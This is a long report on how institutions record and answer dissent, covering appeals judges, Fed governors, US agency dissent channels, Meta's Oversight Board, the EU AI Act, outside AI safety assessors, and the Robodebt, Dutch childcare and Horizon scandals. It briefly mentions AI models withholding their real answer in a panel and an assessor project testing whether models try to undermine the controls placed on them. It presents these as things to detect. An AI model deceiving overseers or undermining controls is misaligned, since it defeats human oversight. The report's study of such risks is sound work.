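Hansen and colleagues' results suggest a compromise. Publicity seemed to improve the remarks that members prepared in advance but damage the discussion that followed. A committee could therefore publish each member's prepared position and final reasons, and keep the discussion private. That would preserve a losing argument for later readers without exposing every half-formed thought. It would not remove all the pressure to agree, since the FOMC under Greenspan also had a strong norm of consensus, as Hansen and colleagues note. An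 operator of a model panel could do much the same by storing each model's answer before it sees the others. This would also help reveal withholding, where a model states the majority's answer in public but gives a different one in private.

If Swank and colleagues are right, the Fed had already gradually adopted a version of this compromise by the late 1990s, with members arguing freely in private on Monday and giving prepared statements on Tuesday. But the private discussion left out the regional presidents, who were the members most likely to disagree.

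## Do judges and officials dissent for show?

Some dissents are posturing. A judge or official postures by objecting, or staying silent, for the effect on an audience rather than because of the merits. The best evidence comes from American appeals judges, who dissent more than twice as often when they are contenders for an open Supreme Court seat. But judges also keep quiet when they disagree, and an objection made out of ambition can still be correct.

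Nobody can observe a motive, so researchers look for behavior that the case doesn't explain. A judge may dissent more when a promotion becomes possible, or write an opinion after colleagues have finished with the case, when only outsiders can still be persuaded. Objections may also depend on which president appointed the judges rather than on the facts. These patterns don't prove that a dissent was for show, because an ambitious judge may believe every word of it, and judges appointed by the same president often share honest convictions.

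### Why judges keep quiet

No judge has to write a dissent. In the theory of Epstein, Landes and Posner, in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, a judge does so only if, roughly,

influence + reputation + satisfaction of speaking out > effort + ill will from colleagues.

An appeals judge usually gains little from dissenting, because other judges rarely cite dissents. A judge who disagrees may therefore sign the majority opinion anyway, which researchers call dissent aversion.

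The theory predicts fewer dissents in circuits with heavier caseloads, where writing one takes time from other cases. It also predicts fewer in circuits with few judges, where any two judges sit together often and have more to lose from a quarrel. Epstein and colleagues found both patterns. A judge's workload doesn't affect whether a colleague's ruling is right, so some real disagreements probably go unrecorded. But busy judges may also read the file less closely and find less to disagree with.

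Supreme Court justices change sides too, mostly toward the majority. Justice Byron White moved to the majority in 22.5 percent of the cases in which he first voted with the minority, but moved to the dissent in only 3.3 percent of those in which he first voted with the majority. In some of the cases where he joined the majority, it may have persuaded him, and in others he may have decided that a dissent wasn't worth the trouble.

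Dissent aversion can also favor the minority. Suppose two judges mildly prefer one outcome and the third feels strongly about the other. The third can threaten a dissent, which would bring the majority extra work and criticism, and one of the two may give way. The decision is then unanimous, but it reflects how strongly one judge felt and not necessarily the better argument.

### What happens when a Supreme Court seat opens

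A vacancy on the Supreme Court raises the value of being noticed, and appeals judges can't control when one occurs. Black and Owens (2016), in *Courting the President*, used this to test for ambition. They identified contenders, the appeals judges on presidents' short lists of possible nominees, and compared their votes during vacancies with similar votes at other times. They did the same for judges who never made a list. Black and Owens, in *Legal scholarship highlight*, give these estimates for the contenders:

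| Chance that a contender | No vacancy | Vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| votes in line with the president's ideology | 42% | 51% |
| votes for the federal government when it is a party | 27% | 54% |
| dissents | 8% | 18% |

The other judges showed none of these changes, so a general shift in the cases or in the political mood is unlikely to explain them. However, presidents' aides may put judges on a list because of their recent opinions, so dissenting may have made some judges contenders, rather than the other way around.

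The extra dissents may be sincere. If judges normally keep many disagreements to themselves, a vacancy may give contenders a reason to voice them. Ten extra dissents in every hundred cases could explain a nine-point shift toward the president's ideology, since each one turns a vote with the majority into a vote against it. They could less easily explain a 27-point rise in votes for the government, so some contenders probably changed how they voted, not only how often they voiced disagreement.

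Nearly three-quarters of Supreme Court nominees since the Reagan presidency were sitting appeals judges, but there are so many appeals judges that hardly any will be promoted (Epstein, Landes and Posner, *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, 2013). Ambition for the Supreme Court therefore cannot explain most dissents.

Dissenting for show is also hard to prove in a single case. ABA Journal reports that speculation about Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit, often named as a Supreme Court candidate, grew after the 2024 election, when he appeared to move closer to President Trump's view of birthright citizenship. Nobody can know what Ho would have said if he had no prospect of promotion.

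### Dissents for readers outside the court

When a full appeals court refuses to rehear a case, any of its judges may publish a dissent from the refusal. The circuit has finished with the case by then, so the dissent must be meant for readers elsewhere. The judges Larsen and Devins interviewed said these readers were the Supreme Court, judges in other circuits, and anyone else whose attention the dissenter wants, and one judge spoke of colleagues who write for "groupies".

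Larsen and Devins counted 487 of these dissents from 2014 to 2024. Judges who had not sat on the original panel wrote 84 percent of them. Republican appointees made up 51 percent of active judges but wrote 67 percent of the dissents. An earlier study covering 1943 to 2012 had found no such gap. The three judges who wrote the most were all Trump appointees to the Ninth Circuit confirmed in 2019. Some of the judges interviewed suspected colleagues of voting for a rehearing they knew the court would refuse, so that they could write a dissent.

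Yet when the losing party asked the Supreme Court to review a case with such a dissent, the Court agreed 37 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for paid petitions in general. The rate was highest when appointees of both political parties had signed the dissent. Larsen and Devins would still abolish the practice, because they think it damages relations within the circuit and that today's specialist lawyers would find the important cases anyway. If they are right about the lawyers, the dissents mostly mark important cases rather than cause the Court to review them. Nobody has tested this by comparing equally important cases with and without a dissent.

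An attention-seeking style doesn't establish why a judge dissented either. In 2025 Judge Lawrence VanDyke of the Ninth Circuit released an eighteen-minute video with his dissent. In the video, he wore his robe and took guns apart in his chambers. It drew national news coverage, but handling a gun may also be the clearest way to explain how its parts work.

Hume, in *Contesting Legal Truths*, tested whether Supreme Court justices use harsh language strategically, to shame allies who have deserted them. If so, they should be harshest toward colleagues with similar views. Hume used a text-analysis program to score the emotional tone of opinions from the 2005 to 2014 terms, and found that dissents were more negative when the dissenter was ideologically further from the majority opinion's author. The use of a curt "I dissent" after 1990 showed some sign of shaming, but this disappeared once Hume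 controlled for individual justices' habits. Harsh dissents thus seem to express real disagreement more than tactics toward colleagues, although Hume did not test whether justices were trying to appeal to the public.

### Loyalty or conviction?

Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026), in *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, examined 32,771 panel decisions from 2017 to 2025. When one Republican appointee sat with two Democratic appointees, the Republican appointee dissented in about 7.8 percent of cases if appointed by Trump and about 3.4 percent if appointed by another president. Much of this gap came from the quarter of judges who dissented most, and leaving them out reduced it from 4.5 percentage points to 1.8. On panels with three Republican appointees, there was no difference between Trump's appointees and the others.

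Courts assign cases roughly at random, so the gap comes from the judges rather than the cases. But a judge who wants to display loyalty and a judge who sincerely holds more conservative views would both dissent most often from liberal colleagues, and the researchers did not try to distinguish between the two.

In the study, the extra dissents had no visible effect on decisions. Panels with two Democratic appointees reached conservative outcomes about equally often whether the third judge was a Trump appointee or another Republican appointee. If a greater readiness to dissent made majorities compromise, the panels with Trump appointees should have reached conservative outcomes more often. However, the study could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

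### Were Fed governors auditioning?

On July 30, 2025, two Federal Reserve governors dissented from the same decision for the first time since 1993. Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman wanted to cut interest rates by a quarter of a point, while the majority held them at 4.25 to 4.5 percent. President Trump was demanding lower rates and would soon choose the next chair, and both governors later appeared on the administration's list of five finalists. This invited the suspicion that they had dissented to improve their chances of getting the job.

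Waller and Bowman both published their reasons. Waller argued that tariffs would raise prices only once, so the Fed could disregard that increase, and that private hiring had nearly stalled. He had made the same case in a speech two weeks before the meeting. Bowman also pointed to a weakening labor market. On the day their statements came out, the government cut its estimate of job growth in May and June by 258,000. The FOMC lowered rates in September, October and December, bringing them to a range of 3.5 to 3.75 percent.

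In September Stephen Miran, a new governor on leave from his post as a White House adviser, dissented in favor of a half-point cut. Waller and Bowman voted with the majority for a quarter point. If they had wanted only to please the president, they could have joined Miran. Bowman had also dissented a year earlier, under President Biden, when the committee cut by half a point and she wanted a quarter. She favored a quarter-point cut in both dissents, though critics could note that this meant less easing than the committee chose under a Democrat and more under a Republican.

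In January 2026 the committee held rates steady, and Waller and Miran dissented in favor of another quarter-point cut. Waller again cited weak hiring. Two days later Trump named Kevin Warsh as his choice for chair. The committee next changed rates in September 2026, when it raised them, so the January dissents, unlike those of July 2025, did not match the direction of the next change.

Neither Waller's failure to get the job nor the cuts of 2025 shows why he dissented. He could have sought the job without getting it, and an ambitious governor can also read the economy correctly. Anyone deciding whether to revisit the rate could check his published reasons against later figures on jobs and prices, which made those reasons more useful than a guess about his ambition.

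### How a tactical dissent can help

A dissenter who wants to win has a reason to raise issues that the majority would rather avoid. Rice (2015), in *Issue Divisions and U.S. Supreme Court Decision Making*, argues that justices do this to draw a wavering colleague away from the majority, and that the author of the majority opinion must then address the issue to keep that colleague's vote. The lawyers have usually already raised the issue in their briefs.

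Rice used a program that sorts words into topics to analyze 5,609 majority opinions from 1955 to 2009. He measured how far each opinion concentrated on a few topics. If *p* is a topic's share of the opinion and *k* is the number of topics the program uses, the index is

(sum of all *p*² − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

The score equals 1 for an opinion on a single topic. With 25 possible topics, an opinion divided equally between two topics scores 0.48. If a third topic takes up a fifth of the opinion and the first two share the rest equally, the score falls to 0.33.

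Majority opinions were less concentrated when there were more dissents, but the effect was small. Going from no dissents to four lowered the concentration index by about 0.01 at most. The evidence is also weaker than it appears, because Rice used a lenient statistical test for an effect in only one direction.

Complicated cases might both cover more topics and draw more dissents. To check this, Rice compared the topics of 3,601 dissents with those of the majority opinions. Dissents differed more in topic from the majority opinion when the dissenter was ideologically further from the nearest member of the majority, but the dissenter's distance from the majority's author made no difference. This is consistent with dissenters trying to win over the nearest member. But Rice did not examine drafts, so he could not see whether a majority added a topic after reading the dissent.

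If he is right, a dissenter's tactics can improve the record even when they fail to change the vote. The majority has to explain why the issue doesn't alter the result, and a later reader can check that explanation. In the benefit case, a written answer to the objection about the insurer's letter would help the appeals officer, whatever the dissenter's motive.

### Named dissents, unnamed dissents and none

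One way to discourage posturing is to hide who dissented. Dunoff and Pollack (2017), in *The Judicial Trilemma*, argue that this involves a choice among three goals. A court may want judges to be independent, to be accountable to those who appoint them, and to disclose their individual votes, but it cannot have all three in full. If governments can see how a judge voted and can also refuse a second term, the judge has a reason to please them. International courts have given up different goals:

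| Court | Can judges serve another term? | Are individual votes public? | Which goal suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Yes, after nine years | Yes | Independence |
| European Court of Human Rights | No, one term of nine years | Yes | Accountability |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Yes, after six years | No | Visible votes |

Germany chose the same combination as the human rights court. When it allowed its Constitutional Court judges to publish signed dissents in 1970, it also limited them to a single twelve-year term.

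Ending reappointment would still leave judges tempted by promotion. American appeals judges serve for life, but a president can promote them to a higher court, and the contenders Black and Owens studied responded to that possibility. A rule against promotion would remove this temptation, but it would also exclude experienced judges from the higher court.

Hiding names also has a drawback, because readers can't tell whether a dissent came from a usual ally of the majority, whose objection would carry more weight. But they can still read the argument, so an unsigned dissent may be nearly as useful as a signed one to someone rechecking the facts.

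A court that publishes no dissents also loses the record of the defeated argument, unless it preserves that argument in some other form. At the Court of Justice of the European Union, an independent adviser called an advocate general publishes a signed opinion in many cases before the judges decide. If the judges reject the opinion, its argument remains in print, even though nobody outside the court knows how any judge voted. But because advocates general write before the judgment, they cannot point out mistakes in the court's reasoning. They also sign their opinions and serve renewable six-year terms, so they have a reason to please governments. Secret voting removes that reason for the judges.

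## What makes an institution answer a recorded objection?

Whatever a dissenter's motive, an objection can correct a decision only if someone who can change that decision reads the argument and addresses it. An institution can make this more likely by accepting a duty to keep the objection, pass it to someone who can act, reply in writing, and protect the objector. In the benefit case, the welfare agency would store the third model's reasons with the file and send them to an officer who can approve the claim, who would then explain in writing why the insurer's letter does or doesn't change the result. A caseworker who sides with the model against a manager might need protection, though the model itself doesn't.

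### Three procedures in the US government

Several US agencies have formal procedures for staff who disagree with a policy. The most detailed comparison is *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a review of six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

The oldest procedure is the State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from the Vietnam War. In April 1970, about 250 employees signed a statement against the US bombing of Cambodia. President Richard Nixon first wanted to fire them, but they kept their jobs, according to *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*, published by AFSA, the association that represents US diplomats. The department then offered its staff a confidential way to disagree. The chairperson of its Open Forum, where employees discussed policy, objected that the proposed procedures did not require anyone to act on a dissent (The Foreign Service Journal,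 2023). When the department formally created the channel in April 1972, it put the secretary of state's Policy Planning Staff in charge.

The rules provide for "serious, high-level review, and response", according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). The dissenter usually gets a reply within 60 days, but it may only restate the existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, did not recall receiving a formal reply. Much later he heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

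The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the US nuclear industry, created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. It has five steps:

1. An employee or contractor objects to a final decision, either openly or through a surrogate who conceals the objector's name.
2. The program's manager sets up a panel of at least three people, where possible from outside the chains of command involved. One of them should come from a list that the objector supplies.
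3. Everyone agrees on a summary of the issues. The panel then reads internal documents, interviews staff and writes a report.
4. A senior manager, usually the head of a region or office, decides what to do.
5. An employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, whose decision is final.

NASA introduced its process for handling objections after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on and their separate positions, and a manager decides between them. Objectors can appeal all the way to the head of NASA, and have done so at least twice. NASA usually suspends the disputed decision in the meantime. A manager may go ahead anyway, but must accept responsibility for the risk.

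The table shows how far each procedure met the four duties in 2020.

| Duty | State Department | NRC | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the objection | Yes, but the department can withhold it from the public for 25 years | Yes, and the objector can ask the NRC to publish the file | Yes, but in scattered files with no central archive |
| Pass it to someone who can act | Policy Planning Staff, in the secretary's office | Senior manager, then the executive director | Manager, then each level up to the head of NASA |
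| Reply | Usually within 60 days, not always on the merits | A decision based on the panel's report | A decision, with no time limit |
| Protect the objector | Ban on reprisal | Ban on reprisal, optional surrogate | Ban on reprisal, no stated penalties |

An institution can keep an objection on record and still keep outsiders from using it. In 1974 the diplomat Thomas Boyatt criticized US policy on Cyprus through the Dissent Channel. A House committee subpoenaed his memo the next year, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded it to accept a text that mixed Boyatt's words with other material. The original became public more than thirty years later, after a private archive won a lawsuit.

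### What the six-agency review found

POGO examined agency and court records, interviewed former civil servants and political appointees, and obtained unpublished information from three agencies. It found few public cases in which a dissent had changed a policy or led to serious reconsideration. Many employees considered the procedures a waste of time.

This finding cannot be converted into a success rate because the State Department publishes neither the number of dissents nor its replies, and some other agencies did not answer POGO's requests. Much of what the public knows comes from awards AFSA gives to dissenters, which favor memorable cases and tend to miss less visible successes and failures.

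Low use is just as hard to interpret. State Department employees have typically used the Dissent Channel five to ten times a year, apart from a surge in the late 1970s. The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion process averaged a little over three cases a year between 2010 and 2018. Employees may be afraid to object, but they may also have easier ways to be heard. Donald Steinberg, who helped create a similar channel at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in 2011, remembered only one submission during his time there. But more staff brought concerns directly to his office after the agency announced the channel.

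The NRC also has a simpler process for objections to decisions that are not yet final, and employees used it almost fifteen times a year over the same period. It may be popular because it involves less work. It also lets a manager change a decision without having to admit a mistake.

POGO considers dissent procedures that require a ruling, as at the NRC and NASA, much more likely to lead to identifiable changes than those that only make leaders aware of a dissent, as at the State Department. The subject of the dissent may explain part of the difference, because agencies mostly require rulings on technical questions, and a panel can test a claim about reactor fuel against evidence more easily than a claim about the right policy on Syria. For technical disputes, the Department of Energy also requires a manager to get a senior official's approval before departing from a panel's recommendation.

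### Objections that changed something

The clearest success is a case at the NRC, where managers rejected an employee's objection to how the agency had handled an issue with nuclear fuel. He appealed, and in 2019 the agency clarified its policies and procedures. The executive director wrote to him that the agency had made or would make several important changes "as a result of your willingness to participate in this process". Officials who make a correction rarely credit the objection for it. The case also shows the value of an appeal, since the procedure failed the first time.

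At USAID, José Garzón used the new channel in 2013 to complain that the agency employed too few Hispanic staff. According to Steinberg, the agency responded by examining its hiring standards and found that it was screening out applicants without a master's degree, who were disproportionately from minorities. It then changed the standards. But Garzón wrote that his dissent "bounced like a dead cat", so he and the official who ran the channel evidently disagreed about how well it worked.

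The evidence that an objection changed policy is weaker in the case of David Holmes, a diplomat who argued in 2013 that overlapping offices were confusing US policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan. The American Foreign Service Association gave him an award and credited his message with making the State Department's leaders reassess their approach. The Obama administration reportedly planned to close the special office he had criticized, and the Trump administration did close it. Either administration might have made the same decision without his message.

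Objections can also succeed on less dramatic subjects. One winner of a 2023 AFSA dissent award persuaded the State Department to provide benefits to the same-sex partners of staff it employs locally abroad, according to The Foreign Service Journal. The award recognizes dissent in general, though, so the winner may not have used the Dissent Channel.

### Fear of reprisal

The State Department has long banned reprisals against dissenters, but enforcement has been mild. The 1998 edition of its *Foreign Affairs Manual* provided for disciplinary action against anyone who retaliated against a dissenter or leaked a message. In 1978 a department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia, who had then been forced to retire. The board removed the bad ratings from Purcell's file, but the ambassador kept his post for another three years. In the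 1990s Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, received a formal reprimand for retaliating against two subordinates, but she also kept her job.

Diplomats have a particular reason to be cautious about dissenting because the department dismisses those who go too long without a promotion. A supervisor can quietly punish a dissenter with a slightly worse assignment. Cassidy once advised a colleague to use the channel only if the issue was the most important of her career.

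In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had used the NRC's Differing Professional Opinion process reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings or a change of duties. In a 2013 survey of people who had used its process for objecting to unfinished decisions, 75 percent of respondents said they had received a worse performance rating as a result. Neither survey proves retaliation, because few people use these processes and those with a grievance may be more willing to answer. But surveys of users also miss people who were too afraid to object. In an agency-wide survey in 2015, 20 percent of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

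NASA's separate safety reporting system, created after the *Challenger* disaster, protects employees by hiding their names. They mail their concerns to a contractor, who removes identifying details before passing the reports on. An investigator who works out who wrote a report has to withdraw from the case. The system received at least 808 reports in its first 33 years, or almost 25 a year. Anonymity works best when the facts are convincing without the reporter's testimony. When only one engineer knows about a fault, describing it may identify them.

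### Minority views at Meta's Oversight Board

Few institutions publish minority objections to automated decisions, but Meta's Oversight Board comes close. It reviews whether Facebook and Instagram were right to remove or keep a post, and software makes many of these decisions first. A five-member panel hears each ordinary case and tries to reach a consensus. If it can't, the majority decides, and the published ruling can explain what "a minority" thought but doesn't name any of the panel's members.

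Under the Oversight Board's rules, Meta must carry out a ruling on an individual post within seven days, unless that would break the law, and respond publicly to policy recommendations within 60 days, but it doesn't have to reply to the minority. In the Board's 2021 ruling on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, for example, a minority wanted Meta to require suspended users to acknowledge their wrongdoing before they could return. When Meta announced Trump's return in January 2023, it set out heavier penalties for new violations but no such requirement.

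Nobody appears to have counted how often later rulings adopted an earlier minority's position. A researcher could do so because the rulings are public, but the results would be hard to interpret. Panels change from case to case and their members are anonymous, so if a later panel sided with an earlier minority, readers could not tell whether the argument had persuaded new people or the original dissenters were now in the majority.

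### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The welfare agency's panel would count as high-risk if the agency were in the EU. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can trace how they work and spot risks. The agency would generally have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It would also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let those people disregard or reverse its output.

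None of these provisions specifically requires the agency to keep a losing model's answer or respond to it. A developer could design the log to include every model's reasons, or only the final result and some technical data. Even a complete log might be gone by the time the claimant appeals a year later, because the minimum retention period is six months.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on most kinds of high-risk systems. The agency would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to reply, but the duty is to the claimant. The agency might give the majority's reasons without mentioning that a model had disagreed.

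Disagreement has more force in one case, when a system identifies somebody remotely from a face or another physical trait. Except in some police and border uses, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, so one reviewer's objection is enough to stop the action.

As adopted, the Act would have applied most of these duties to benefit systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. On that timetable, about another year would pass before the Act required the agency to keep any logs.

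### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun letting assessors from independent organizations check their safety claims. Assessors who disagree with a company can record an objection, but they have no vote in its decisions.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

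Three weeks later, METR published its disagreement in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave readers METR's conclusions but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table described which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that redactions had hidden nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

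A British House of Commons committee asked for the full version of the companion report. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused because the missing information could help other AI developers move faster. White broadly agreed with the report's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, but did not mention the early-warning threshold. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it with the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

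Assessors may also prompt a company to revise its own account. In May 2026, METR published its original review of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated version (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to change the public report broadly as the updated review anticipated. METR's criticism may have led to the changes, or Anthropic may have decided on them independently.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for different work. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes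 a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.

| Assessor | What it may publish | What the company may remove or block | What the assessor may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its risk assessments | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
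| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on released models | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce can disclose redactions, so readers will know when a conclusion rests on evidence they cannot see. They still cannot check the conclusion, and a heavily redacted objection shows them little more than that someone objected. A reader inside the company may be better able to check it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This fulfills the duty to pass an objection to someone with power. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to that committee, but its published terms do not require OpenAI to answer the findings themselves.

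The terms offer less to employees who disagree with OpenAI's safety claims. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo may disclose any refusal to confirm. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that such conversations help assessors find their blind spots, and criticized assessors' lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it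 expects to deepen the relationships over time. Even so, an employee who fears reprisal cannot count on approaching Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

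## What became of written objections when automated decisions went wrong?

In three public scandals involving computer systems, an official or a lawyer objected in writing years before the authorities put things right. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from welfare recipients who often didn't owe it. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches, relying on figures from its faulty accounting software, Horizon. The objections helped later inquiries much more than they helped the people affected at the time.

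The objectors were officials and lawyers giving advice, and none had lost a formal vote. Others could set their advice aside without the ruling that some official dissent procedures require. The three systems were automated to different degrees. Robodebt calculated debts with little human checking. Horizon only calculated what a branch should hold, and people decided whom to prosecute. In the part of the Dutch affair relevant here, a fraud team made the main decisions.

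### Robodebt and the advice of 2014

Robodebt looked for people who had received too much income support. A program took each person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services (DHS) invited the person to explain. DHS billed anyone who couldn't show that the program was wrong.

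Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000, then loses her job. She claims income support for the other half and correctly reports no earnings. The program spreads the $26,000 over the whole year and treats her as having hidden $1,000 in every fortnight of her claim. DHS had a hint of the problem before the scheme began, because it found in its own analysis in December 2014 that averaging made debts about 13 percent larger.

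A second department, Social Services (DSS), was responsible for welfare policy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how DSS staff examined the plan. On November 7, 2014, David Mason, the acting head of a policy branch, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation". He warned that the debts could be wrong and that DSS could not defend them before a tribunal. On December 18, a department lawyer, Simon Jordan, gave formal advice in milder words, writing that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

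Mason's colleagues agreed with him. One of them, Murray Kimber, told several others on November 12 that they would "take this off the table" and inform DHS once they had the legal advice. Nobody told DHS before Christmas. Two DSS officials who had met the DHS team in October later testified that they had found the idea laughable, or so bad they wanted to swear, but neither had told DHS so. The Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS had passed on the November advice at the time, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*.

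DSS raised its concerns in early 2015, and for a while they seemed to have worked. Kimber later recalled a meeting on February 27 at which DHS presented a revised plan and said the plan would not change how the government assessed income. In March a cabinet committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The objectors had little reason to keep objecting to a method that DHS had apparently dropped, but DHS then used averaging anyway. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials while the departments prepared the proposal.

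The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 after heavy public criticism and asked DSS for any legal advice on averaging. A DSS lawyer found Jordan's 2014 advice and said that it fell within the request, but the department's first reply left it out. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had omitted it to mislead the Ombudsman.

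When the Ombudsman asked again, DSS sent the advice, but combined it with a new, more favorable opinion and said that DHS had changed the plan since 2014. The Royal Commission found that the new opinion was wrong and that its author had been under pressure. DSS also held back Jordan's instructions, which would have shown that he was asked about much the same method. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who had read the correct objection, wrongly found that the scheme complied with the law, partly because he couldn't see which plan the objection referred to.

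The scheme continued for another two and a half years. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against the government in five Robodebt cases and testified that he lost his post afterwards, according to The New Daily (2024). In March 2019 a government solicitor advised DHS that the scheme was probably unlawful. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that DHS dropped its claim against Madeleine Masterton and so avoided a court ruling on averaging. Mason had predicted in 2014 that the department could not let such debts reach a tribunal.

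In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, also found that averaging broke the law. The government announced in November that it would no longer raise debts on averages alone, and it later cancelled the existing debts and repaid the money it had collected. These decisions followed new legal advice, five years after Mason's email. The inquiries used the old documents to establish what officials had known. In March 2026 the commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four others. It referred neither of the two for prosecution, because much of the evidence was inadmissible in a criminal court.

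### Sandra Palmen's memo

In 2014 the Dutch tax authority stopped childcare benefits for about 300 families who used a childminding agency it suspected of fraud, and demanded that many of them repay earlier benefits. Officials called the case CAF 11, after the fraud team that handled it. The authority also used a computer model to choose benefit claims for checking, but CAF 11 began with suspicions about the agency rather than a score for each family.

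Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist who advised the benefits office, wrote a memo about the case in March 2017. The chair of a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, later said that Palmen had recommended compensating the parents. Managers held an away day on March 14, and working groups met on March 16 and 23, according to the government's *Herziene antwoorden op de op 21 oktober jl. gestelde vragen*. The office did not follow her advice.

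In November 2019 an official committee led by Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, recommended compensation for the CAF 11 parents. Palmen had recommended it two years and eight months earlier, but the public still did not know about her memo.

Some staff knew about the memo, though. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het memo Palmen* (2021) describes how government auditors circulated a draft report on the affair in March 2020. A specialist in the benefits office commented that three years earlier, managers had rejected a proposal to end the CAF 11 case, and a colleague asked to see the document. The auditors had never received the away-day minutes, so they missed any reference to the memo in them. The memo surfaced later in 2020, during a parliamentary inquiry.

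The memo then became evidence that the tax authority had received a clear warning. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (2022), the state secretary agreed that prompt action in March 2017 could have prevented much misery. But the memo did not show who was responsible for ignoring it. Rapporteurs for the Tweede Kamer noted in December 2022 that PwC could not establish how far top officials and politicians had been involved.

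The affected parents still have trouble getting their records. Their lawyers told RTL Nieuws that the authorities do not provide the underlying documents even when explicitly asked.

### Simon Clarke's advice on Horizon

The Post Office introduced Horizon in 2000. The software recorded every transaction at a branch and calculated how much cash and stock should be there. If the branch held less, the sub-postmaster who ran it had to make up the difference. The Post Office also brought its own prosecutions for theft, fraud and false accounting.

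Sub-postmasters could not use Horizon itself to dispute a figure. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) explains that they had to telephone a helpline, and that the Post Office then treated the shortfalls they challenged as undisputed debts. Josephine Hamilton called the Horizon helpdesk 26 times between 2003 and 2006. Fujitsu, which built the software, kept logs of its faults, and the Post Office had a contractual right to see them. But the court knew of no case where the Post Office had given those logs to a defendant before the High Court litigation over Horizon, which began in the late 2010s.

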